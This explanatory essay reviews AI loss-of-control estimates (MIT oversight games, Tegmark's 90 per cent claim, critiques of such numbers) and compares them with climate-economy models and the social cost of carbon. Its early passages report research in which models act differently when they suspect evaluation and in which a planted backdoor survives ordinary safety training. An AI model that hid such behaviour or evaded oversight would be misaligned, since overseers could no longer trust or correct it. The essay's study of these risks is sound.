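An unreliable Narrator would distort the ratings. If it named the wrong winner at random in one game out of ten, a Guard that should win 5 per cent of its games would appear to win 14 per cent, and a true gap of about 510 rating points would look like 315. Random errors therefore make mismatched players look more evenly matched than they are. A Narrator biased towards dramatic escapes would instead make Guards look too weak. Comparing its verdicts with those of human security experts would help to distinguish random errors from bias, but even perfect verdicts on plans would not show whether a model could carry them out, or would try to.

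More realistic tests also have problems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that a model's statements about whether an attack was harmful poorly predicted whether it attacked in a replayed test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reported that a newer model nearly always considered that it might be in an evaluation, which makes its behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

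There is also new evidence on whether an overseer could turn a stronger model into a trustworthy one, a step that the MIT chain takes for granted. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how much corrective training models of different sizes needed to reach fixed safety targets, having registered the analysis and decision rules in advance. The effort is modelled as

B = aN^α

where N is the size of the model and a is a constant. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than size.

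For one family of small text classifiers, the computing power needed to resist a type of attack grew in proportion to model size raised to the power 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. Canale then trained open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting stated preferences for things like power and survival. It was 0.89 for correcting sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user believes, but that estimate was too uncertain to show whether effort grew more slowly than model size.

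These results are more encouraging than the MIT success rates, but they measure something else. The trainers already knew which answers were wrong, whereas the main difficulty in overseeing a stronger system is finding out which ones are. Extrapolation is a problem here too, because the exponent rose towards 1 among the larger models for both false answers and stated preferences, and Canale makes no claim about today's leading systems.

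The hidden-behaviour test is closer to the situation in the chain. Canale planted a backdoor, a response that appeared only after a particular trigger, in five Qwen2.5 models. A defender who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor with 128 to 256 training examples. When the defender didn't know the trigger, ordinary safety training left the backdoor in place in four of the five models. An overseer could therefore train a stronger model, see no remaining fault, and promote it to Guard with the backdoor intact.

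## The claim of a 90 per cent risk and the dispute over such numbers

Few of these qualifications reached the public. In May 2025 the Guardian reported that Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and one of the oversight paper's four authors, had calculated a 90 per cent probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* brought the story to a wider audience. It also repeated Tegmark's demand that companies building superintelligence calculate the Compton constant, the percentage chance that they will lose control of it.

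### Where the 90 per cent comes from

Tegmark explained his reasoning in a late 2025 debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. In the transcript, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he describes the MIT work as an attempt to calculate how often the most popular approach to controlling superintelligence would fail. He says the approach failed 92 per cent of the time "in our most optimistic scenario", and invites anyone with a better idea to publish it. He puts the chance of losing control at "definitely over 90%" until someone does, and as long as companies can legally launch superintelligence with nothing like the US drug regulator to stop them.

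The figure therefore comes partly from the games and partly from Tegmark's wider judgement. The part from the games does not match the paper's headline results. The lowest of the four failure rates, for Debate, is close to 50 per cent, and the highest, for Wargames, is 90.6 per cent, still below 92 per cent. Some of the rates would be higher with a gap wider than 400 points, but that would be a more pessimistic scenario.

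Even if the 92 per cent figure is correct, it is only the chance that one chain of overseers fails. To treat it as the risk of losing control of superintelligence, Tegmark has to assume that a company builds a superintelligent system, relies on this method and has no other safeguard that works. He also has to assume that the system tries to escape, whereas every Houdini in the games did so because the researchers told it to. These assumptions may be reasonable, but the games provide no evidence for them.

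His estimate also applies only if AI stays unregulated. Quoting "a 90 per cent risk" without that condition obscures his argument for regulation and implies that regulation cannot affect the risk.

Ball's own figure was about 0.01 per cent, some 9,000 times lower than Tegmark's. He later wrote that he had made it up on the spot because he does not take the concept seriously. The two men were also estimating different things. The host had asked Ball about a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, while Tegmark's figure was for loss of control, which people might survive.

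Ball's more substantial objection was that forecasters treat AI like a meteor about to hit a society that doesn't change. He argued that people adapt, and that past forecasters of disruption have tended to overlook this. The MIT formula is open to this criticism because it leaves out the possibility that people will stop the project or add a safeguard after a step fails.

### The control half-life

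A 1 per cent risk every year halves the chance of keeping control in about 69 years. Engels and colleagues call this period the control half-life. For a risk p on each occasion and an interval τ between occasions, it is

t½ = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

| Chance of losing control on each occasion | Half-life, in intervals | Chance of still having control after ten occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 90% |
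| 10% | 6.6 | 35% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1 in 10 billion |

The 0.3 in the last row should not be taken literally, because the formula treats risk as if it accumulated smoothly between occasions. The chance of keeping control stays at 100 per cent until the first occasion, then drops to 10 per cent.

The formula is more useful for working out the highest p that a safety target allows. If a government wanted a 99 per cent chance of keeping control for 50 years, p could be no higher than about 1 in 5,000 with one occasion a year, or about 1 in 60,000 with one a month. Engels and colleagues point out that policy might make the occasions rarer as well as less dangerous. Halving their frequency doubles the half-life whatever p is, but if p is 90 per cent, this only delays a probable disaster by one interval.

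The formula gives misleading answers when people are unsure of p and use their average guess. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 50 per cent. The average is 25.5 per cent, which gives a 0.3 per cent chance of still having control after 20 occasions. The correct answer is 41 per cent, because there is an even chance that p is 1 per cent, in which case control will probably survive all 20 occasions. When experts are as divided as Tegmark and Ball, no single half-life can represent their views.

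### What the physicists calculated before and after Trinity

The constant is named after Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Some of the project's scientists had wondered whether a nuclear explosion could start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn up the atmosphere. In their MIT paper, Engels and colleagues tell a story they call apocryphal, in which Compton supported the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945 because he and his colleagues had estimated the odds of such a catastrophe at less than 3 in 100,000. PC Gamer gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million.

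Neither figure matches the source of the story, a 1959 article that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote after interviewing Compton. According to Nautilus, Buck wrote that Compton would go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million. The paper's figure is ten times that, and PC Gamer's is one-ninth of it. A decimal-place error would explain the first difference, and someone turning "three in a million" into "one in three million" would explain the second.

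Buck's figure is doubtful too. Nautilus notes that many of her quotations from Compton repeat passages of his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory, thought she had misunderstood Compton completely and said, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

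Bethe based his confidence on physics. In a 1946 article, reprinted as Bethe (2020), he argued that nuclear reactions must be less frequent in the material around an exploding bomb than at the centre of an ordinary star, because the star is much hotter.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out a fuller calculation in August 1946. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a patch of hot air with the energy it would lose as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed that every collision produced a reaction, which made ignition look far easier than it was likely to be. They still found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to their report as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

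The report appeared a year after Trinity, so it cannot have persuaded Compton. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the earlier reasoning was probably similar. He has found references to a 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller but has never seen it.

This kind of calculation produces a safety margin instead of a probability. If a reaction cannot sustain itself even under the most dangerous assumptions, nobody needs to know how likely those assumptions are. The argument itself could still be wrong, and the physicists acknowledged this. Their report ends by recommending further work, because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". Teller had told a colleague in 1945 that the risk was greater at the first test, when their conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". In 1979 two scientists at the Lawrence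 Livermore laboratory calculated that the oceans would need 20 times more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to ignite.

Tegmark has asked for something similar for AI. In a LessWrong comment that drew the paper's comparison with aircraft and reactors, he called it "crazy to launch AGI without quantitative risk bounds". But the MIT percentages are not bounds. To get a bound, the researchers would have had to choose every uncertain assumption to make oversight look worse, and then show that oversight still worked. Their assumptions lean in both directions; the lack of special training, for instance, may have weakened either side. There is also no well-understood process, equivalent to radiation loss, that limits how good a Houdini can get.

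Before the underwater nuclear test of 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that people might turn against science in general if scientists seemed casual about a possible catastrophe and their safety argument later turned out to rest on flimsy evidence. Advocates who cite a weak estimate of danger run a similar risk.

### The case against using these probabilities

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made the best-known case against such numbers in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology. They object to governments basing policy on these forecasts, not to forecasting as research. A government has to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, to the people affected, and it can do that only if the forecaster can explain the forecast. Narayanan and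 Kapoor see three ways to convince a sceptic, and they argue that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

The usual way to estimate a risk is to count similar events. Car insurers, for example, look at the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI does not have one. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

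Forecasters can sometimes rely on theory when they have no record of similar events. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. They can extrapolate to large impacts because the system is purely physical. The course of AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and no comparable theory covers either.

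That leaves personal judgement, backed by the forecaster's success on other questions. The most thorough such exercise that Narayanan and Kapoor know of is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which AI experts and trained forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, though few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the forecasters' was 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 per cent or less.

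Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy can't settle which group to believe, because ordinary scoring barely penalises exaggerated small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other does too, except that it reports any probability below 1 per cent as 1 per cent, even a one-in-a-million risk. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, so the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and even then their scores differ only slightly. If each forecasts a different set of events, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster came out ahead under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

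These huge numbers depend on how the example is set up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1 per cent, about 1,000 would be enough. A tournament devoted to rare events could therefore expose someone who habitually overestimates their probability. But it would not show that skill at forecasting bank failures or dam collapses carries over to forecasting AI extinction, which is a harder problem to solve.

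Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule also encourages higher estimates, because someone who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens, while someone who guesses too high loses very little.

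Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of how little meaning the numbers have once they reach officials. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. They would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using the word "optimist".

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

One reply is to build the reference classes anyway. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, combined several, including the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he weighted the classes. His estimates of the chance that AI takes control of the resources people now control, which is closer to what Tegmark means, ranged from 5 to 60 per cent, so even the highest was well below Tegmark's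 90 per cent. Freitas Groff concludes that there is a case for concern that does not rest on speculation. But his highest estimate for extinction is more than 1,600 times his lowest, and a sceptic could cite that as evidence of how much depends on the choice of class.

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development and predict that restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader who commented on the essay asked how anyone could be confident of that prediction if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader thought that policies should also help if it is high.

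Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a defensible principle for deciding who has to justify a law, but it is not evidence about what the law would do. The prediction that restrictions would backfire needs its own support, which the unreliability of other people's forecasts does not provide. Their claim that trained forecasters' numbers deserve more trust than AI experts', if anyone's do, has a similar problem. They base it on research about other subjects, although they have just argued that success in forecasting other subjects tells us little about forecasts of extinction from AI.

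Another reader asked what human behaviour the probability was based on. Analysts can estimate asteroid risk as if nobody tried to deflect the asteroid, and compare it with the risk if somebody does. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. A policymaker needs to know how much a particular rule would reduce the risk, which a single overall probability cannot show. Tegmark at least specified that his estimate was for a world without regulation, but he gave no matching figure for a world with it.

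### Which objections apply to a simulation

The MIT games avoid some of these problems. Engels and colleagues produced their own events and counted who won, so they did not need a historical reference class. Their critics have to ask whether Mafia or Backdoor Code resembles supervising a real AI system. That is easier to investigate than whether the industrial revolution resembles superintelligence, because researchers can make the games more realistic and see whether the results change.

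The scoring problem hardly affects the games, because it arises from the difficulty of testing very small probabilities, and the MIT failure rates are large. If the formula gives a Guard a 10 per cent chance of winning and the true chance is 50 per cent, 20 games will reveal the error about 98 times in 100. Doubts about a forecaster's record also matter little, because anyone can rerun the games without trusting the people who designed them.

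The lack of a theory is still a serious objection to the MIT formula. Nobody has explained why skill at catching deception should keep rising in a straight line with Chatbot Arena ratings. The asteroid calculation also extends a pattern from observed cases to unobserved ones, but astronomers can explain that pattern.

Bias can also enter through the choice of a simulation's games and rules, and of which result to quote. A campaigner for regulation could accurately cite the Wargames result, and an opponent could just as accurately cite the Debate result from the same paper.

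Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a model cannot be used to calculate the probability that it is wrong, or the size of the risk if it is, so anyone who wants an overall probability has to estimate both by judgement. Tegmark did this when he went from a failure rate in a game to the chance that humanity loses control of superintelligence. More games could correct the failure rate, but his judgement about everything outside the games is an expert's guess, subject to all of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections.

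## Climate-economy models and the social cost of carbon

Climate policy has used numbers that are part measurement and part judgement for longer than AI policy has. Since 2008, US agencies have estimated the social cost of carbon, which is the harm, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Most estimates come from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy and the climate to estimate the effects of emissions and policies. Economists still disagree about whether these models should have as much influence as they do, and successive administrations have used values from about $1 to $190 a tonne.

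### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to a price

The most widely used of these models is DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus has developed since about 1990. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the latest version, DICE-2023.

The model treats the world economy as producing a single good from labour and capital. Emissions depend on how much the economy produces, how much carbon dioxide each unit of output releases and the share of emissions that policy prevents. A simple model of the carbon cycle then calculates how much of the gas stays in the air. Each doubling of its concentration eventually warms the planet by 3 °C, with a delay because the oceans heat up slowly.

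Next comes the damage function, the equation that turns warming into economic loss. If T is the warming in degrees since 1765, the share of world output lost is

D = 0.003467 × T²

At 3 °C of warming, the estimated loss is 3.1 per cent of output. About half of that (1.6 percentage points) comes from a review of published damage studies. Another point comes from a study of tipping points, thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system change abruptly or irreversibly. Barrage and Nordhaus added the last half point by judgement, to allow for harms that the studies leave out.

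To price carbon, one can imagine running the model twice, the second time with one extra tonne of emissions in 2020. The second run has slightly more warming and slightly less consumption in each later year. The social cost of carbon is the sum of those consumption losses, with later ones reduced by a discount rate. It is $66 when the model assumes that current policies continue.

### What the discount rate does

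A discount rate converts future losses into today's money. Economists usually build it from two parts:

r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is the rate at which people's wellbeing counts for less merely because they live later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The formula includes ηg because a dollar lost by a rich descendant matters less than one lost by a poorer person today.

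The first part, ρ, is an ethical choice. Cai (2025) reports in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* that the 2016 version of DICE set ρ at about 1.5 per cent, while the economist Nicholas Stern argued for about 0.1 per cent. If η is 1.45 and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, the discount rate is 4.4 per cent with DICE's value and 3 per cent with Stern's. Harm worth $1,000 a century from now is then worth $13 today at the higher rate or $52 at the lower. Two economists who agreed on everything about the climate could therefore differ fourfold on how much to pay to prevent that harm.

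Barrage and Nordhaus ran DICE-2023 with several constant discount rates:

| Discount rate | Value today of $1,000 of harm in 100 years | Social cost of carbon in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8 | $32 |
| 4% | $20 | $49 |
| 3% | $52 | $87 |
| 2% | $138 | $176 |
| 1% | $370 | $485 |

Lowering the discount rate from 5 to 1 per cent multiplies the social cost of carbon by 15. Replacing the damage function with one about three times as severe raises it less, from $66 to $124. More climate data could help settle which damage function is right, but not the value of ρ.

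### Two damage functions that nearly agree at 3 °C

Economists have some evidence about the harm from small amounts of warming and almost none about large amounts. Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, showed how much this can matter. He started with the damage function from the 2008 version of DICE, which gives consumption as a share of what it would be without warming:

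C = 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)²)

He then added one term:

C = 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

The new term is negligible at low temperatures and grows very quickly near 6 °C. The table shows the loss under each equation, with DICE-2023 for comparison.

| Warming | DICE 2008 | Weitzman's alternative | DICE-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| 4 °C | 3.7% | 8.9% | 5.5% |
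| 5 °C | 5.6% | 24.6% | 8.7% |
| 6 °C | 7.9% | 50.0% | 12.5% |

At 3 °C, Weitzman's two equations differ by less than a percentage point, which is too little for existing damage studies to tell them apart. At 6 °C, one gives a loss of 8 per cent and the other 50 per cent. (Weitzman's losses are in consumption, after converting every kind of harm into its equivalent in consumption, while the DICE-2023 losses are in output.)

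Weitzman chose the 50 per cent figure, along with a 99 per cent loss at 12 °C, and then worked out the constants that would produce both. He acknowledged this: "All damage functions are made up—especially for extreme situations." His equation shows that a modeller can match the accepted estimates for mild warming and still get almost any result for severe warming.

Nordhaus has given similar warnings about his own model. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) put a "warning label" on the damage function for large temperature increases, because they had calibrated it only for 1 to 4 °C, in the working-paper version of their study, *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*. Under current policies, DICE-2023 reaches 3.6 °C by 2100, so some of the later damage probably comes from outside the calibrated range. A lower discount rate gives those later years more weight, which makes the social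 cost of carbon depend more on the least reliable part of the damage function.

The MIT oversight estimate also extends fitted lines beyond the data, so it has the same weakness. But DICE's users at least know which temperatures its damage function covers, because Barrage and Nordhaus state the range next to the equation.

### Weitzman's argument for insurance

Weitzman was mainly concerned about the combination of uncertain damage and uncertain warming. He considered three probability distributions for climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. All three gave a 50 per cent chance that it is above 3 °C and a 15 per cent chance that it is above 4.5 °C. But the chance that it is above 10 °C was 1.4 per cent under one distribution, 0.1 per cent under another and less than one in a million under the third. As with the damage functions, evidence about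 the middle of the range did little to constrain estimates of the extremes.

He then assumed that greenhouse gases settled at 750 parts per million, roughly the level some models had recommended approaching. Under the middle distribution, there is about a 19 per cent chance of eventually reaching 6 °C of warming, which would eliminate at least half of all consumption under his alternative damage function. With the 2008 function, losing half would take more than 20 °C of warming. Weitzman puts the chance of that at 0.1 per cent, but his own temperature table implies less than 0.01 per cent.

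Weitzman concluded that the main reason to limit emissions is to insure against catastrophe, much as people insure a house without expecting it to burn down. Waiting to see how bad warming gets would work poorly, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time. He cited a study in which about 70 per cent of the increase in atmospheric carbon dioxide since pre-industrial times remained a century after emissions stopped.

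This argument doesn't need a precise probability of disaster, but the probability must be large enough to justify the cost of prevention. Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, accept the case for insurance but warn against thinking only about catastrophes. Ordinary warming is much more likely, and they expect it to do serious economic harm, especially in developing countries.

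### Stern's argument about missing risks

A damage function can also be too low because modellers left out what they could not measure. Stern (2013), in *The Structure of Economic Modeling of the Potential Impacts of Climate Change*, argues that this happened at every stage of the modelling. Climate models generally omitted methane from thawing permafrost and the collapse of land-based ice sheets. Models of the effects on people omitted mass migration and the wars it might cause. Stern thinks it reasonable to leave out what nobody can model well, but adds that "omissions from a model should not imply omissions from the argument".

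He also objects that in most of the economic models, warming reduces output in the year it occurs but doesn't slow the underlying growth of productivity. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is 7.2 times its original size after a century, so warming would have to destroy 86 per cent of its output before it was smaller than it is today. A model built this way therefore almost rules out a future in which climate change makes people poorer than they are now.

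The result is very different if warming slows growth itself. If growth fell from 2 to 1.5 per cent a year, output after a century would be 39 per cent lower than without warming. The yearly change would be hard to detect in economic statistics, which helps explain why economists still disagree about whether climate damage is temporary or lasting.

Nordhaus told Stern that there was not enough evidence to extrapolate reliably above 3 °C, and he called damage estimates for higher temperatures "placeholders". Stern thinks these are far too low. Later revisions have moved in his direction, with the damage coefficient almost doubling between the 2016 version of DICE and DICE-2023. *Challenges and innovations in the economic evaluation of the risks of climate change* (Rising, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) also found wide agreement that economic estimates omit some of the biggest risks.

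Leaving a possible climate catastrophe out of a model can only make the estimated cost of emissions too low, whereas the omissions from the MIT games could make the estimated risk too high or too low.

### Attempts to measure structural uncertainty

Cael and colleagues fitted six versions of a climate equation to the temperature record and estimated how much the choice of version affects projected economic damage. Under one emissions scenario, uncertainty about which version to use added 2.9 times as much spread to the damage estimates as uncertainty about the best version's parameters. Under a scenario with higher emissions, it added 4.6 times as much. The choice of version added more spread than the parameters did with every damage function and discount rate they tried. These ratios cover only uncertainty about the physics, so including uncertainty about the damage function would widen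 the overall spread.

Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, included that doubt by varying the shape of the damage function as well as its parameters. They found that limiting warming to less than 2 °C by 2100 was worth the cost at discount rates of 2 per cent or lower, even if cutting emissions turned out to be expensive. Barrage and Nordhaus reached a similar result with a simpler model. Warming of 2.6 °C in 2100 was optimal under their preferred settings, but the 2 °C target passed their cost-benefit test at a 2 per cent discount rate. The two models treat damage quite differently but support the same target at the same discount rate.

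Other changes to a model's structure have larger effects on the social cost of carbon. Cai describes a study he co-authored that added five tipping points to a version of DICE, including the loss of the Greenland ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. Passing one tipping point could make the others more likely, and together they raised the social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. Nordhaus had found that the loss of the Greenland ice sheet alone made little difference. Cai considers the two results consistent, because his study also found little difference when the tipping points did not affect one another.

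### Pindyck's charge and the replies

The economist Robert Pindyck thinks climate-economy models should not guide policy at all. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he asked what the models tell us and answered, "Very little." In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), he called them "close to useless" for policy analysis and said even this was generous.

He accepts that the models are useful for teaching how emissions, warming and the economy fit together, but he objects to using them to produce numerical estimates. Modellers can choose the discount rate and the damage function almost freely, and those choices largely determine the result. A modeller who already favours a policy can therefore find settings that support it. The result looks scientific because it comes from a computer, and officials may not realise that it reflects the modeller's opinion.

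Modellers often respond to uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which they run the model thousands of times with randomly chosen inputs and report the spread of results. Pindyck argues that this adds nothing if nobody knows which probabilities to give the inputs or which equations to use. Suppose damage is 3.1 per cent of output at 3 °C of warming. If it rises with the square of temperature, it will be about 12.5 per cent at 6 °C, and if it rises with the cube, it will be about 25 per cent. A simulation that varies only the coefficient of the squared version will never include the cubed one, however many times it runs. Rising and colleagues also point out that modellers often draw inputs independently even when physical limits tie them together.

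Pindyck's criticism of the damage function has held up better than his criticism of the climate science. He expected the key facts about climate sensitivity to remain unknown for the foreseeable future, but the UN's climate panel narrowed its likely range from 2–4.5 °C in 2007 to 2.5–4 °C in 2021. Damage estimates have not converged similarly, and Barrage and Nordhaus still describe their model's damage function as highly uncertain.

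Metcalf and Stock begin their defence with the fact that US agencies must compare the costs and benefits of major regulations. An agency that leaves out the harm from carbon dioxide in effect values it at zero, which they argue is the one value everyone knows to be wrong. They see the social cost of carbon less as a number than as a process in which officials publish an estimate, explain how they got it and revise it as evidence improves. They also reject the idea that uncertainty automatically calls for weaker policy. In some economic models the best response is caution, while in others it is stronger action against the worst outcomes.

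Pindyck would rely on expert opinion, perhaps with the help of simple and transparent models. Metcalf and Stock consider this and several other alternatives, and conclude that the government's model-based process is better. Their criteria include whether outsiders can understand the method and reproduce the result. DICE does well on both because Nordhaus publishes the model, so anyone can replace the damage function and run it again, as Weitzman did with his own. An expert who just says "$100 a tonne" gives critics much less to examine, but Pindyck's point is that nobody would mistake that answer for a measurement.

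The defenders have shown that an agency needs some value and that a model is a reasonable way to produce one, but not that the value is accurate, and Metcalf and Stock expect large uncertainty to persist. Their argument also applies to AI. If a government's cost-benefit analysis of an AI safety rule left out loss of control because nobody could estimate it, the analysis would count the benefit of preventing it as zero. That would be a reason to include some estimate, but it would not justify choosing the MIT figures in particular.

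Keppo, Butnar and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the possibility space*, offer a different defence. They respond to six common criticisms of integrated assessment models, concerning:

- how the models represent different kinds of people and firms
- how new technologies spread
- capital markets
- feedback between energy and the wider economy
- the choice of policy scenarios
- how people interpret and use the results

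Keppo and colleagues point out that the models vary widely, so a criticism of one may not apply to another. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses all the models together. But their defence is mainly concerned with models that map out ways to cut emissions, and none of the six criticisms is about damage functions or discount rates. It therefore leaves Pindyck's main objections unanswered.

### What changed the official US value

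In 2006, the US agency that sets fuel economy standards assigned no value to reducing carbon dioxide emissions because published estimates varied so widely. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008, ruling that the value was "certainly not zero". Metcalf and Stock recount that the agency then proposed $7 a tonne, the average of a $14 estimate of the harm to the whole world and a low value of zero for the harm to the United States alone.

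Other agencies chose their own figures until an interagency group set a common one in 2010. The group ran DICE and two other models, FUND and PAGE, a total of 150,000 times for each of three discount rates and weighted the models equally. The table shows the main official values since then. The first two are in 2007 dollars and the rest in dollars from about 2018 to 2020.

| Period | Value of a tonne emitted in 2020 | Discount rate | Losses counted |
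|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $26 | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2016 | $42 | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2017 to 2020 | About $7 or $1 | 3% or 7% | United States only |
| 2021 | $51 | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2023 | $190 | 2% | Worldwide |
| Since 2025 | None | | |

The rise from $26 to $42 is the clearest case of better modelling changing the estimate. The group kept its discount rates and its method but used newer versions of the three models, with revised damage functions and a fuller treatment of sea-level rise.

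The fall in 2017 came from policy choices, not new evidence about the climate. President Trump disbanded the group in March of that year and withdrew its reports, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide* describes. Agencies kept using the same three models but counted only losses within the United States, which cut the value to about $7. Using a 7 per cent discount rate cut it further, to about $1. Climate models cannot settle whose losses to count, and there are arguments on both sides. Agencies answer to Americans, which favours counting only domestic losses. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had argued in 2014 that emissions do harm everywhere and that the United States wants other countries to consider the harm they cause to it.

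The Biden administration restored the earlier estimate in 2021. The increase from $42 to $51 reflects only inflation since 2007.

The EPA's 2023 figure of $190 reflected both new science and a lower discount rate. DICE-2023 gives a rough idea of how much each contributed. In that model, lowering the rate from 3 to 2 per cent doubles the social cost, from $87 to $176. The official value rose by a factor of 3.7, so the lower rate would explain a factor of about 2, and new models and data would explain the remaining factor of about 1.8. The lower rate also partly reflected evidence, since market interest rates had fallen for decades.

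Different models give similar estimates when they use the same discount rate. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, which presents one of the models that the EPA used, gives $185 at a 2 per cent rate, close to the $176 from DICE-2023. Nearly all of the difference between the EPA's $190 and the $66 in DICE's main run therefore comes from discounting. But the models draw on much of the same research and may leave out the same things, so their agreement does not show that they are right. The $185 estimate also has a 90 per cent range of $44 to $413.

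On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump disbanded the interagency group again. In his order, he criticised the calculation's scientific basis and told the EPA to consider dropping it from federal decisions. In May 2025, the White House budget office instructed agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions except where the law plainly required it. Pindyck had made a similar complaint about weak science, but he thinks the possibility of a catastrophe should be the main reason for strict limits on emissions, and he wanted to find another way to set the value rather than set it to zero.

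The social cost of carbon also remains in policies outside the federal government, and Lesser (2025) notes that states have used it in rules on electric vehicles and renewable energy. When two governments' figures differ, the first things to check are the discount rate and whose losses each government counted. A government that adopted a risk threshold for AI could change its estimates just as easily, for example by counting only failures that cause harm within its borders.

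### The retracted Nature study

A damage estimate can be wrong because of errors in the data, even when everyone agrees on the method. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in Nature. They used records from regions around the world to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth. They allowed one year's weather to reduce growth for several years afterwards, the kind of lasting damage Stern wanted models to include.

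Their estimate was far higher than most. According to the press release, quoted in The Honest Broker's *Too Big to Fail* (2025), past emissions had already committed the world to a 19 per cent loss of income by 2050, even if emissions fell drastically from then on, and this loss was six times the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C. Retraction Watch's *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change* (2025) puts the loss at $38 trillion a year by 2049. By comparison, DICE-2023 estimates a loss of 4.4 per cent by 2100 under current policies.

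The Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum for central banks and financial supervisors, soon based the damage estimates in its updated climate scenarios on the study, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*.

Nature published two critiques in August 2025. In one, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed that the results depended heavily on Uzbekistan, whose economic data for the late 1990s contained implausible swings. Leaving it out reduced the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions from 62 to 23 per cent. In the other, Christof Schötz argued that the study's uncertainty range was too narrow because Kotz and colleagues had treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they were. Neighbours share weather and economic shocks, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred unrelated places.

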